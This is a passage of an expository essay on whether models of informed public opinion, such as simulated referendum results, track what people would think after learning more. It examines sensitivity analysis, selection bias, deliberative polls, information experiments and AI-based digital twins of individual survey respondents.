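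This calculation, called a *sensitivity analysis*, shows how large the hidden difference between informed and uninformed voters can be before the result changes. It doesn't measure the actual difference, which can't be estimated from the same survey because *d* is the error in the left side of the earlier equation. The calculation also assumes that 58.7% is accurate. If sampling error had made that figure three points too high, the majority would hold only until *d* reached about 8.

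Someone therefore has to judge whether 12 points is plausible. Measured traits can give a rough sense of scale. In Ahlstrom-Vij's earlier model, holding authoritarian attitudes fixed reduced the information effect by 2.6 points. To overturn the 58.7% estimate, unmeasured traits would have to make a little more than three times that difference, all in the same direction. By that comparison, 12 points looks fairly large.

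That comparison may not be fair, because an unmeasured trait could matter more than any trait in the survey. A Leave campaigner might find 12 points believable, thinking it obvious that people who enjoy reading about politics are unusually fond of European institutions, while a Remain campaigner might find even 3 points generous. If the modeler publishes the formula, both can insert their own number and at least see exactly what they disagree about. But if the result is to decide an election, somebody must choose a number or a limit for everyone. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen use their estimate less ambitiously, to caution politicians who claim to know the will of the people. For that purpose, it may be enough that the result could easily have been different.

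### Why some people know more than others

To judge *d*, we need some idea of why certain people become informed. Ingham and Wiens base an objection on this question in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. They mainly target *epistocracy*, a system that gives political power to citizens who demonstrate knowledge, as in Brennan's proposal to reserve the vote for the competent.

Supporters of epistocracy claim that knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, meaning for the option that is in fact best. They conclude that knowledgeable citizens are more likely to vote correctly than others. Ingham and Wiens show that this doesn't follow. Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe statins to people already at high risk.

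Informed voters could be right less often than uninformed ones even if knowledge helps everyone who acquires it. Suppose knowledge raises anyone's chance of voting correctly by 10 percentage points. Without it, committed partisans would be right 45% of the time and everyone else 60% of the time. If only the partisans study, informed voters will be right 55% of the time and uninformed voters 60%. An exam that selects informed voters would then make the electorate less likely to vote correctly.

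Ingham and Wiens think this kind of *selection bias* is realistic because knowledge isn't spread at random. Some people have better opportunities to learn, such as a university education, and those opportunities are related to race, income and health. People also have different motives for learning. Since one vote so rarely matters, the few people who study politics probably have some other reason, such as wanting to win arguments or to confirm what they already believe.

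Modelled democracy doesn't select voters, and it avoids part of the objection. If rich people know more and also favor lower taxes, the model can compare informed and uninformed people within each income group. But Ingham and Wiens extend their argument to a version of the proposal that Brennan calls Government by Simulated Oracle. They ask why, among people with the same measured traits, some get perfect scores and others don't. The reason might be ambition, intelligence, personality or a taste for partisan argument. Any of these could also affect how people vote, and surveys rarely measure them all.

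The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to informed preferences, because Ingham and Wiens ask whether the simulated voters would choose the best option, while Ahlstrom-Vij asks what the actual voters would choose if they knew more. A partisan's bias doesn't distort the estimate of his own informed preferences, since the view really is his. It causes error when the model uses his views to predict those of an apathetic neighbor of the same age and income. The neighbor might learn every fact the partisan knows without acquiring his loyalties, but the model's prediction for the neighbor will include some of those loyalties as an effect of information. With this adjustment, the objection applies, and it amounts to saying that unconfoundedness is probably false.

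It doesn't show which way the error goes. Ingham and Wiens cite evidence that conscientious people do better at school and, in some settings, are more conservative. If conscientious people also know more about politics and were more likely to vote Leave, then a model that ignores conscientiousness would *underestimate* informed support for Remain, and *d* would be negative. Ingham and Wiens conclude that we have no reason to expect simulated voters to do better than actual ones. That seems too strong a conclusion about estimates of what voters want. Hidden differences make the 58.7% figure uncertain, but someone with good reason to think they amount to less than 12 points can still conclude that Remain would win.

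They also describe an arrangement that would avoid the bias. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra has proposed choosing a random group of citizens before each election, inviting them to a course, and letting those who take part vote. If everyone in the group attends, the new voters differ from the public only in what they have learned. Brennan's version adds an exam, which brings back the bias because ambitious or partisan people may be more likely to pass. For a modeler, this suggests teaching people chosen at random instead of relying on those who taught themselves.

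Supporters of epistocracy can reply that parallel objections apply to democracy. Giving more power to less informed citizens also increases the influence of whatever other traits they have. For instance, some reformers would give young people's votes extra weight because they will live longest with the results, but young people may also be less experienced. If possible hidden traits are enough to dismiss a proposal, they are enough to dismiss this one and many other democratic reforms. Ingham and Wiens accept that their objection gives no reason to favor universal suffrage.

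A similar reply applies to the referendum. Someone who rejects the model and treats the official 48.1% as the public's reflective verdict is assuming that learning would have no overall effect. As an estimate of what informed voters would want, 48.1% is only one possible value between 15.6% and 89.6%. But an election doesn't have to be an estimate of anything. People can accept its result because they took part and everyone's vote counted equally, and those reasons don't apply to a modeled result.

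### How do we know that one group is a guide to another?

Scientists face a similar difficulty when they use animals to learn about people. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the *extrapolator's circle*. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. Researchers study rats because they can't ethically give people substances that might cause cancer. But to know that rats are a good guide, they must know that the substance works similarly in humans, and if they already knew how it worked in humans, they wouldn't need to study rats.

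A modeler can't observe what uninformed voters would think if they knew more, so she studies informed voters instead, much as a medical researcher studies rats to learn about humans. But to know that informed voters are a good guide, she must know something about how uninformed voters would respond to information, which is what she wanted to find out.

Steel's solution is to compare the process in stages. Aflatoxins caused cancer in rats but not in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal humans resemble. They compared how each species breaks the toxins down and found that mice, unlike rats and humans, are extremely effective at making them harmless at a late stage. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of genetic damage as rat cells. The researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without causing cancer in people.

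The modeler could try something similar with the villagers. Learning about the dam changes what people believe about floods and electricity, and those beliefs affect their opinion of the dam. She can test the second step on both informed and uninformed villagers by describing imaginary dams with stated effects and asking which ones they would accept. If the uninformed would give up the river for about the same amount of electricity as the informed, the informed are more likely to be a good guide to what the uninformed would conclude. If the uninformed would accept much less electricity, she has found a difference that a knowledge test and a list of demographic traits would have missed.

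This evidence would still be incomplete, because learning might change how much people care about the river. In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?*, Khosrowi (2021) notes that researchers can't learn some things just by observing people, such as how they are disposed to respond to something they have never experienced. Trott also notes that social processes may be less stable than biological ones. In a Malaysian village, an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first nearly everyone gained. Then landowners needed to harvest faster, so they rented machines, and poor laborers lost wages. Informing a whole village could also have unexpected effects, because today's informed villagers formed their views among neighbors who knew little, and a village where everyone knew the facts might argue about the dam quite differently.

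Khosrowi argues that the circle is a matter of degree, and calls it the *extrapolator's bind*. The more a researcher learns about the target group to justify an extrapolation, the less the original evidence adds. If the modeler taught 20 uninformed villagers about the dam, their reactions could help her decide whether to trust the survey, but if she taught 300 of them, she could count their answers and would no longer need the model. Khosrowi also points out that modest conclusions need weaker assumptions than precise ones. "Information would help Remain" needs less support than "Remain would win", which needs less than "Remain would get 58.7%".

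### Pharmacists and headache pills

In some cases, informed people seem to be a much better guide. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (2015), Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues studied why Americans pay extra for national brands. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 online for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same active ingredient and dose. Shoppers who chose Bayer might have known about a real advantage, or they might have been mistaken.

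Bronnenberg and colleagues combined surveys with households' purchase records from 2004 to 2011. The average household chose national brands for 26% of its headache remedies, compared with 9% for households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. Pharmacists correctly identified the active ingredient in national brands 89% of the time, compared with 59% for the average respondent. The researchers note that their method parallels Bartels's study of uninformed voters.

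The researchers' key assumption is that a brand's true benefits are the same for informed and uninformed shoppers. If pharmacists want the same things from aspirin as everyone else, their choices show what everyone else would buy if they knew as much. This is the unconfoundedness assumption again, but here the researchers can say much more in its favor.

People who could name all five active ingredients in the survey bought far more store brands than people who could name none, but thrifty shoppers may read labels because they want to save money. Comparing occupations is less open to this objection, since thrift is unlikely to be why someone becomes a pharmacist. High incomes don't explain the result either. Lawyers earn more than nurses and have more schooling, but nurses know more about headache remedies and buy more store brands. Health workers who weren't currently employed also favored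 store brands, so staff discounts and free samples can't be the whole explanation.

If health workers were just thriftier, they should also have bought more store-brand salt and sugar, but they generally didn't. Chefs did, choosing store brands for 77% of these purchases, compared with 60% for the average household. Chefs also bought more store-brand headache remedies, which is weak evidence that some general trait may be involved. But among households that knew all the ingredients and thought store brands were just as safe, education and occupation made little further difference, as we would expect if knowledge and beliefs explained the original gap.

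Bronnenberg and colleagues also argue that their comparison, if anything, understates how much other shoppers are mistaken. Doctors and pharmacists probably care at least as much about the quality of medicine as other people do, which would lead them to buy more national brands if those brands were better. For the referendum, nobody has an equally convincing argument about whether *d* is positive or negative.

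The method doesn't automatically favor the cheaper product. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. For most of these products, even chefs were willing to pay for the brand, which suggests that many shoppers got something they wanted.

Even with aspirin, information could do more than correct a mistake. Some people may get more relief from a pill because they trust the brand. As Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge, telling them the pills are the same could take away that benefit and leave them worse off. A pharmacist's choice is then a poor guide to what is best for them, even if the pharmacist is right about every ingredient.

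### When a difference is a preference

The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2008 post on Econlib, supports simulations of informed opinion but warns against applying them carelessly to shopping. No model predicts everyone's choices, and statisticians call the unexplained part the *error term*. Caplan suggests that "person-specific preferences" might be a better name. A shopper who buys Bayer when the model predicts the store brand might be confused, or might like the easy-open cap.

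Caplan thinks this matters less in politics, because everyone lives under the same policy and the modeler needs only the overall distribution of opinion. That is true if personal preferences average out in the same way among informed and uninformed people. If a love of the river is more common among villagers who never took an interest in politics, the predicted distribution will be wrong too. Even a correct distribution wouldn't justify telling a particular villager that the model's prediction is what he really wants.

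Caplan also warns that preferences can cause knowledge. People who know a lot about reptiles buy more reptiles, but mostly because they liked reptiles first. He expects less of this in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. But Ingham and Wiens argue that if most people have little practical reason to learn about politics, those who do learn may be the people who enjoy it or already have strong views.

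The aspirin case is easier because most shoppers want the same thing, which is to get rid of a headache safely without wasting money. They differ in what they believe about the pills, and laboratory tests can check those beliefs. Ingham and Wiens make a similar exception for choosing between two bridge designs. Engineers may differ from the public in class or gender, but those differences needn't affect which design they judge better, and a panel can exclude anyone with a financial interest.

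Suppose the question instead is whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. Doctors know far more than most people about pain and how well drugs control it. They would also have to carry out the law, and some chose medicine because they were committed to preserving life. If doctors opposed the change more often than a retired teacher's friends did, the reason might be their knowledge, their role, or values they held before medical school. Matching them with the teacher on age, income and religion wouldn't show which explanation was right. A laboratory test also couldn't show that the doctors had correctly weighed suffering against preserving life.

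The modeler can still use what doctors know without using their votes. She could ask them how often severe pain persists despite treatment, and combine their answers with how much the teacher says she cares about pain, independence and the risk of pressure on patients. This resembles correcting Ben's belief about the tariff while keeping his weights. The doctors need to be reliable only about medicine. But this method leaves out anything the teacher might come to value if she spent time with dying patients, as the doctors have.

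## Do people who become informed end up where the models predict?

In the dam survey, the modeler predicted that 80% of the less informed villagers would oppose the dam once informed, but the true figure might have been 55%. She could test this by choosing 50 of these villagers at random, teaching them about the dam and asking them again. If about 40 of them then opposed it, that would support her prediction. If only 27 or 28 did, the villagers who were already informed were a poor guide to the rest.

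Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, came close to testing this. He estimated what a better informed public would think, using the same respondents for both the regression method behind modelled democracy and *deliberative polling*, in which researchers give people information, let them discuss it, and record their opinions before and after. The two methods gave broadly similar estimates across a range of prominent policy areas. Both indicated that political awareness strongly affects individuals' preferences. Many of these effects canceled out, so public opinion as a whole usually moved only modestly, although it moved substantially on a significant minority of issues.

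The agreement is encouraging because the methods tend to go wrong for different reasons, so their errors would regularly match only by coincidence. In a regression, the loyalties of people who follow politics can look like an effect of knowledge. A deliberative poll avoids this problem because it changes what particular people know, but a slanted briefing or a few persuasive participants could push everyone in the same direction.

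Agreement between the methods is hard to interpret, though, because they don't give people the same amount of knowledge. The regression predicts what people would think with full marks, but a few days of discussion probably won't get them there. Suppose the regression predicts that full marks would raise opposition to the dam by 12 points, and a weekend course takes people halfway to full marks. If only knowledge matters, and each bit matters equally, the course should raise opposition by about 6 points. If it raises opposition by 12, the two estimates agree, but either the regression's estimate was too low or something besides knowledge changed people's views.

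Sturgis compared estimates of collective opinion, which can agree even when a model is wrong about many individuals. Suppose ten uninformed villagers are split five to five over the dam, and the model predicts that eight will oppose it once they learn more. After the course, eight do oppose it. Three supporters may have changed sides, or all five may have done so while two opponents moved the other way, in which case seven of the ten changed their minds.

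An election result depends only on the total, but Ahlstrom-Vij's claim that the estimate is what the voter really wanted also depends on how well the model predicts individuals. To test this, the modeler could record each villager's predicted chance of opposing the dam before the course begins. She could then check whether about two thirds of the people given a 67% chance end up opposing it, and whether her predictions are more accurate than assuming that nobody will change their mind.

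### A weekend of discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s. At the first deliberative poll, in Manchester in April 1994, 301 people from across Britain discussed what to do about crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the event and the method. The organizers interview a random sample of the public, invite them to a meeting, and send them a booklet with arguments for and against the main proposals. At the meeting, participants talk in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators, and question panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end, they fill in the same questionnaire as in the first interview.

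The Manchester weekend had about eleven hours of sessions, roughly half of them in small groups. Kirby, a journalist at the *Independent*, reported that the share of participants who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% before the weekend to 38% afterwards.

About a third of the 869 people the organizers had interviewed took part. Luskin and colleagues found that the participants were still highly representative, but they call the event a quasi-experiment because it had no randomly assigned control group. They also count everything between the invitation and the last questionnaire as part of the treatment. Many people start reading more news and arguing with their families weeks before they arrive, and they continue the discussion in the bar. A change of opinion could come from any of this.

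*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* isolated the effect of the formal discussions at a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed airport expansion before revenue sharing between towns, and the other half discussed them in the reverse order. Partway through, only half had discussed the airport, though all had received the same invitation. The formal discussions accounted for much of the overall change on one issue but not on the other. The researchers suggest that deliberation has larger effects on less salient issues, which seems plausible, since people have probably heard fewer of the arguments about them.

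More recent polls have produced some very large changes. In June 2025, 175 registered voters from across Pennsylvania spent a long weekend deliberating in Philadelphia, while a control group of 502 answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. These results come from the organizers' own summary, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025).

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
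|---|---|---|
| US military support for Taiwan if China invades | 35% | 69% |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 25% | 50% |
| Protect single-family-only zoning | 46% | 61% |
| Grants for community land trusts | 66% | 44% |
| Raise defense spending by 5% a year | 44% | 29% |
| Term limits for state legislators | 78% | 78% |
| Replace the Affordable Care Act with grants to states | 28% | 28% |

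The changes don't all favor one party, so a simple political slant in the event is unlikely to explain them. The summary gives no figures for how the control group's answers changed, so we can't subtract the changes that would have happened anyway because of the news or because people were answering the same questions twice. This hardly matters for Taiwan, since it is hard to believe support would have doubled over the same period without the event. It matters more for the many proposals where support moved by five or ten points.

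If a third of the participants could change sides on Taiwan in a few days, many of them may have started with no view at all, like Dan in the tariff example. The weekend would then have helped them form an opinion rather than uncovered one. A regression could still have predicted the 69%, if well-informed Pennsylvanians already supported defending Taiwan at that rate. But the prediction would describe what people tend to conclude after a certain kind of education, and it wouldn't show that they had wanted this all along.

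Two deliberative polls can also produce conflicting results. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes an earlier national event, at which 523 Americans met in Dallas in September 2019. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals on which the parties held extreme positions. Democratic support for "baby bonds", a government fund for each newborn that would grow until the child turned 18, fell from 62% to 21% as participants considered the cost.

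The Pennsylvania voters discussed almost the same idea for their own state and also weighed its cost, but support among Democrats fell only from 57% to 50%. We can't treat both 21% and 50% as the informed Democratic view of baby bonds. The proposals, participants and years differed, and perhaps someone in Dallas explained the cost more vividly. A model that predicted 35% would have been about equally wrong about both events. To know whether a model has failed, we need to know how much the results vary when organizers repeat a deliberation.

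Deliberation has a clear advantage over regression when hardly anyone knows much about the subject, because regression requires data from informed people and deliberation can inform them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial uses but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalized an action. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 forum in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions. The organizers compared the two groups with control groups of 273 and 67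 people, respectively.

### Telling people a few facts

Researchers can also give people one or two facts without any discussion. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, did this in randomized survey experiments with facts about particular policies. Many Americans don't know, for instance, whether crime is rising or falling, or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He found that such facts significantly influence people's political judgments, and that tests of general political knowledge don't adequately capture this influence.

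The effect was greatest among the people who already knew most about politics. This is awkward for the regression method, which uses those people as its standard. The villagers who got full marks in the dam survey might have changed their minds more than anyone if the modeler had told them something specific about the dam that they didn't know. Their opinions, though better informed than their neighbors', aren't the ones they would hold with full information.

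In September 2004 the polling firm MORI asked 1,975 people in Britain for their opinions on public services and other issues, gave them a short quiz, then told them the right answers and asked whether knowing them changed their views (Bobby Duffy and Harvey Cole, Prospect, 2005). About a fifth of those who had been wrong said they were prepared to change. If everyone who considered switching did so, the balance of opinion on some issues would reverse. For example, the share who thought the National Health Service was improving would rise from 21% to 37%, while the share who thought it was getting worse would fall from 36% to 34%.

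Most supporters of Britain's membership in the European Union had underestimated its cost. When MORI told respondents the figure, support fell from 47% to 38% and opposition rose from 38% to 47%. In Ahlstrom-Vij's simulations, which used surveys from more than a decade later, being informed increased support for membership. Both results could be right, because they address different questions. MORI told people only the cost of membership, and telling them how much trade depended on it might have had the opposite effect.

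Duffy and Cole also describe a slower change outside an experiment. Support for an elected regional assembly in northeast England fell from 59% in February 2003 to 39% by the summer of 2004 and 29% by October, and 22% voted for it in the November referendum. Throughout this period, opposition was strongest among people who claimed to be well informed. A modeler who had used these people's views in early 2003 to predict everyone else's would have got the direction of the change right. But voters were hearing from campaigners as well as learning facts, so this wouldn't show that knowledge had changed their minds.

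### When beliefs change and preferences don't

People sometimes accept a fact without changing their opinion. In a randomized experiment published in 2015, Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues gave Americans information about income inequality. The information had a large effect on their views of inequality but only slightly changed which taxes and benefits they favored. During the 2017 French presidential campaign, Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed voters correct figures about refugees to counter misleading claims by the candidate Marine Le Pen. The voters' knowledge improved, but their support for her didn't fall.

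One explanation is that these people already held the view they would reach on reflection. Anna, for example, still supported the tariff after learning how unlikely it was to save jobs. A researcher who told her the true figure would see her belief change but not her preference. Her response would be sensible, because the fact wasn't important enough to change her decision.

The other explanation is that the treatment fell short of reflection. Reading a number on a screen takes a few seconds, and people may need much longer to work out what it means for a policy they have supported for years. Some may not trust the number. Among the MORI respondents who wouldn't reconsider, about a third challenged the figures or said they didn't trust the government, and another third said things were different where they lived. Duffy and Cole suspect that others didn't want to admit to an interviewer that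 they had been wrong.

Kuziemko and colleagues' results partly fit each explanation. The researchers attribute some of the small effect to low trust in government. Someone can be appalled by inequality and still doubt that the government would spend extra taxes well. A longer course might either remove that doubt or confirm it. In one large exception, support for the estate tax doubled when people learned how few estates pay it. So participants could change their minds about a tax when the fact they learned was directly about who would pay it.

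The modeler can't tell from an average effect near zero which of these explanations is right, but measuring people's values beforehand could help. If Ben learns the true chance and still supports the tariff, his opinion doesn't fit his earlier answers about imaginary tariffs. He may care about something she didn't ask about, or he may not have thought the matter through yet. She can ask him which it is. If Anna still supports the tariff, the modeler has nothing to explain, because Anna's support fits her earlier answers.

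### Would voters stand by their choice?

Lau and Redlawsk's finding that about 70% of voters had chosen correctly came from a more direct test of individuals. Participants followed a mock election campaign on a computer, with far more information about the candidates than anyone could read, and then voted. Afterwards, the researchers let them study the candidates in full, asked whether they would still have voted the same way, and counted those who said yes as having voted correctly.

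This comes close to the regret that Ahlstrom-Vij relies on, because each voter judges his own choice after learning what he missed. Researchers can also check a model against these judgments. Lau and Redlawsk found that they could predict people's own judgments of their correct vote reasonably well from information available in ordinary surveys. They then used such information to estimate that about 75% of voters chose correctly in the five presidential elections from 1972 to 1988.

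The 70% may be too high, since people like to stand by what they have done. The experiments also tested only a small extrapolation. Participants learned more about the candidates, but nobody taught them whether the candidates' policies would work, or asked them to rethink what they wanted from a president. They were all like Fred when he asked for the wrong box. A model that does well on this test has shown it can match people to candidates, which is useful but much easier than predicting what they would think of the dam after a year of study.

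### What a weekend can validate

Organizers of a deliberative poll choose the briefing, the experts and the length of the event. Like a modeler's choice of knowledge test, each of these choices is part of an idealization. In Manchester, the *Independent* drafted the briefing and provided the moderators. At the AI agents forum, which involved companies such as Meta and Microsoft, academics and nonprofit organizations vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy. Vetting makes an obvious slant less likely, but the vetters must still decide which considerations matter.

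The Pennsylvania briefing on early voting shows how easily a relevant fact can be overlooked. It listed better access as an argument for 11 days of early voting and higher cost as an argument against. According to Spotlight PA (2025), participants in one group didn't consider that Pennsylvania already let voters request, complete and return a mail ballot at an election office, which had caused long lines and confusion. They mainly discussed early voting as something the state might not need because it already had mail ballots. Support among all participants still rose from 61% to 71%, and might have risen further if everyone had known about the lines.

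At the end of that weekend, 93% of participants agreed that their groups had covered the important aspects of the issues. But they could have noticed a missing consideration only if they already knew about it. Their approval is still some evidence that they didn't feel bullied or misled, because participants who did would probably have given lower ratings.

People may also learn less than organizers hope. An observer at Tomorrow's Europe, a deliberative poll on the European Union, complained on openDemocracy that the briefing had many differing opinions but few facts. According to openDemocracy's *On knowledge and democracy*, after three days of discussion one group still chose to ask the experts what the European Parliament does. If a regression had predicted different opinions from the ones these participants reported at the end, it might still have been right about people who knew more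 than they did.

In openDemocracy's *The problems of deliberative polls*, Arthur Lupia argued that the organizers of Tomorrow's Europe should state their goals more clearly and turn them into testable hypotheses. They seemed to assume that deliberation leads to better opinions. "Better" could mean that participants answer more factual questions correctly, keep the same opinions for longer, or vote more in line with their stated values. A poll could test any of these. But if "better" means closer to what people would think after proper reflection, the organizers can't test that assumption by comparing opinions before and after deliberation, because they have already assumed that the later ones are closer.

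Althaus objects that a few days of instruction don't give people the habits of thought that come with being well informed. Someone who has followed local politics for twenty years remembers which promises the council broke, and knows what to ask when an engineer says that a dam is safe. A villager can learn the engineer's figures in a weekend without learning what to ask. Gilens's results fit the objection, since people who knew more about politics made more use of new facts. If Althaus is right, the opinions that the regression predicts are a better target than the opinions people reach after brief instruction, because the informed people in a survey have had years to develop these habits.

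The regression doesn't track uninformed people as they become informed. Luskin and colleagues point out that survey researchers have to compare different people and control for a limited set of traits, whereas a deliberative poll can raise the knowledge of particular people and record whether their views change. The poll idealizes people's knowledge only modestly, but real villagers go through it, and they can complain about the briefing or refuse to be persuaded. That seems a good reason to trust the poll over the regression when they disagree about what people would think after a few days of learning. The poll has much less authority on what people would think after twenty years of following politics, and the regression may still fail to separate habits from loyalties.

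None of these studies measured people's verdicts after years of deliberate reflection. The Manchester participants had a weekend, and the MORI respondents had a few minutes. The changes in northeast England took 21 months, but most of that was ordinary life during a political campaign. Mansbridge's standard, which *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* cites, is even more demanding because it requires people to live out each choice. If the government builds the dam, the villager can judge life beside a reservoir from ten years' experience, but he will have to guess what those years would have been like beside the river.

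## Can AI models of individuals close the gap?

The regression behind modelled democracy gives two villagers the same informed preference if they share the same measured traits and test score, even if one of them has spent an hour telling the interviewer about the river. A language model, which is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, could use what that villager said. A modeler can simulate a particular villager by giving the model a description of him, a survey question and an instruction to answer as he would. AI researchers call this input the *prompt* and a simulation built from one real person's data a *digital twin*.

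The description may be a short list of demographic facts, such as age, education and party. It may also include hundreds of earlier survey answers or the transcript of a long interview. The modeler can also *fine-tune* the model by training it further on other people's descriptions and answers. To check a twin, she asks the villager new questions, keeps his answers out of the prompt, and counts how often the twin's answers match his.

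The main attraction of these models for extrapolation is that a simulated villager can read the engineers' report and the families' letters in a few seconds, then start again and read them in the opposite order. But a researcher needs some reason to think the simulation responds to them as the real villager would.

### Predicting what people say now

The largest interview study is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI voice interviewer spent about two hours with each of 1,052 American adults, asking about their life story and their views on society and making up follow-up questions as it went. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 for its main simulations. These results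 cover the 150 core questions that remained after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the interview.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
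| Smaller model, fine-tuned, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulating people from their demographics is hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Simulations based on both interviews and surveys close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is an impressive gain, but it looks even larger when reported as 92% of people's own consistency, because the most common answer already scores 75% on that measure.

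The interviews didn't help in economic games with real money. Simulations that used interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographics alone and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt.

A second line of research has produced weaker results. Toubia (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves for the dataset *Twin-2K-500*, asking about 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and compared each person's answers with those of their digital twin, an AI model of that person. A twin's score was 1 minus the distance between its answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If someone chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin scored 0.833.

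Twins given all 500 answers scored 0.748 on average, and twins given only demographics scored 0.746. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The extra data helped more with ranking people, such as predicting who would be keener on something. Even there, the correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was only about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins given only demographics. Twins were also less accurate for people with less education and income, and the correlations were lower on political questions.

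Newer models don't fully explain why Park and colleagues did better, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without much improvement. The questions may matter more. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people also tend to discuss when they tell their life story, whereas Peng and colleagues asked about topics like hiring algorithms and online advertising. If that is the reason, Park and colleagues' result is less encouraging for our purposes, because the villager has barely thought about the dam, which makes it more like a hiring algorithm than like his religion.

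A group around the physicist César Hidalgo has tried to predict people's choices between policies. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes their experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of proposals from the programs of Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the volunteers and tested them on the other half, giving the models only demographic facts, including political orientation. The best model predicted 76.7% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

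A sensible alternative is to assume that left-wing volunteers always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing volunteers always pick Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers chose one of Lula's proposals, this rule was right 71% of the time, while every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models were also right in 65% to 77% of cases where both proposals came from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

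The models also helped estimate the preferences of the whole group. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers (about 13 people) explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding simulated choices for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. Models that are often wrong about individuals may therefore still be adequate for predicting an election result.

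### Copying the ignorance

All these studies test whether a model matches what the person would actually say or do, which is the standard that *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) states for simulating preferences. Extrapolation requires predicting what the person would say after learning and reflecting, and a better score on the first task won't necessarily help with the second.

Suppose a villager opposes the dam because he wrongly believes it would flood his house. A perfect twin would oppose it too and give the same reason. The modeler could have learned this by asking him. Raising the twin's accuracy from 73% to 100% would make it a better record of his present opinions, including the ones that are based on mistakes.

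Selecting twins for accuracy can even work against her. One twin might repeat the villager's mistake, while another answers as he would if he knew where the water would go. If knowing this would change his mind about the dam, the second twin's answer won't match his current one, so it will score lower. A modeler who keeps the best match will then discard the twin she wanted.

Existing AI twins are imperfect copies of people. Peng and colleagues found that when a question had a correct answer, twins tended to give it even if the person couldn't. A twin that has more facts than the villager isn't necessarily an informed version of him, because the modeler didn't choose those facts and they may not affect the twin's opinions. The twin could answer a quiz about reservoirs perfectly and still oppose the dam because the model associates villagers with opposing dams. Its answer would then represent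 neither the villager's actual view nor the one he would hold if he were informed.

The twins' opinions also differed from people's in particular directions. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms, for example, and more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. The answers alone don't show whether better-informed people would move the same way or whether the companies that trained the models made these answers more likely.

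### Teaching the simulated person

The obvious remedy is to give the AI model of a person the relevant facts and ask it again. Few studies have compared the model's new answers with how real people changed their minds.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison of individuals. The researchers asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six models simulated each participant from their demographics, personality, familiarity with the topic and starting view.

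Five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction when they predicted the final views, though they were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people kept their original view more often than the simulations did, and a program that repeated each person's first answer would have been exactly right about everyone who kept theirs. The models also couldn't predict which comments people found convincing, as their rankings had almost no correlation with the participants' own.

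All six models failed when they also had to guess people's starting views. Leaving out the demographic and personality data made no consistent difference for the three models tested without it. Of the information about each person, only their existing views on the topic clearly helped.

Two other studies used real deliberative polls. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) simulated participants in the 2019 Dallas event from 13 demographic facts each and gave them the event's briefing to read. Five questions asked how much participants agreed, from 0 to 10, with statements about the other party's supporters, such as that they weren't thinking clearly. Real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points on average. Simulated participants became more hostile by 0.50 points with GPT-5.1, became less hostile by 1.0 to 1.4 points with three other models, and hardly changed with DeepSeek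 V3.

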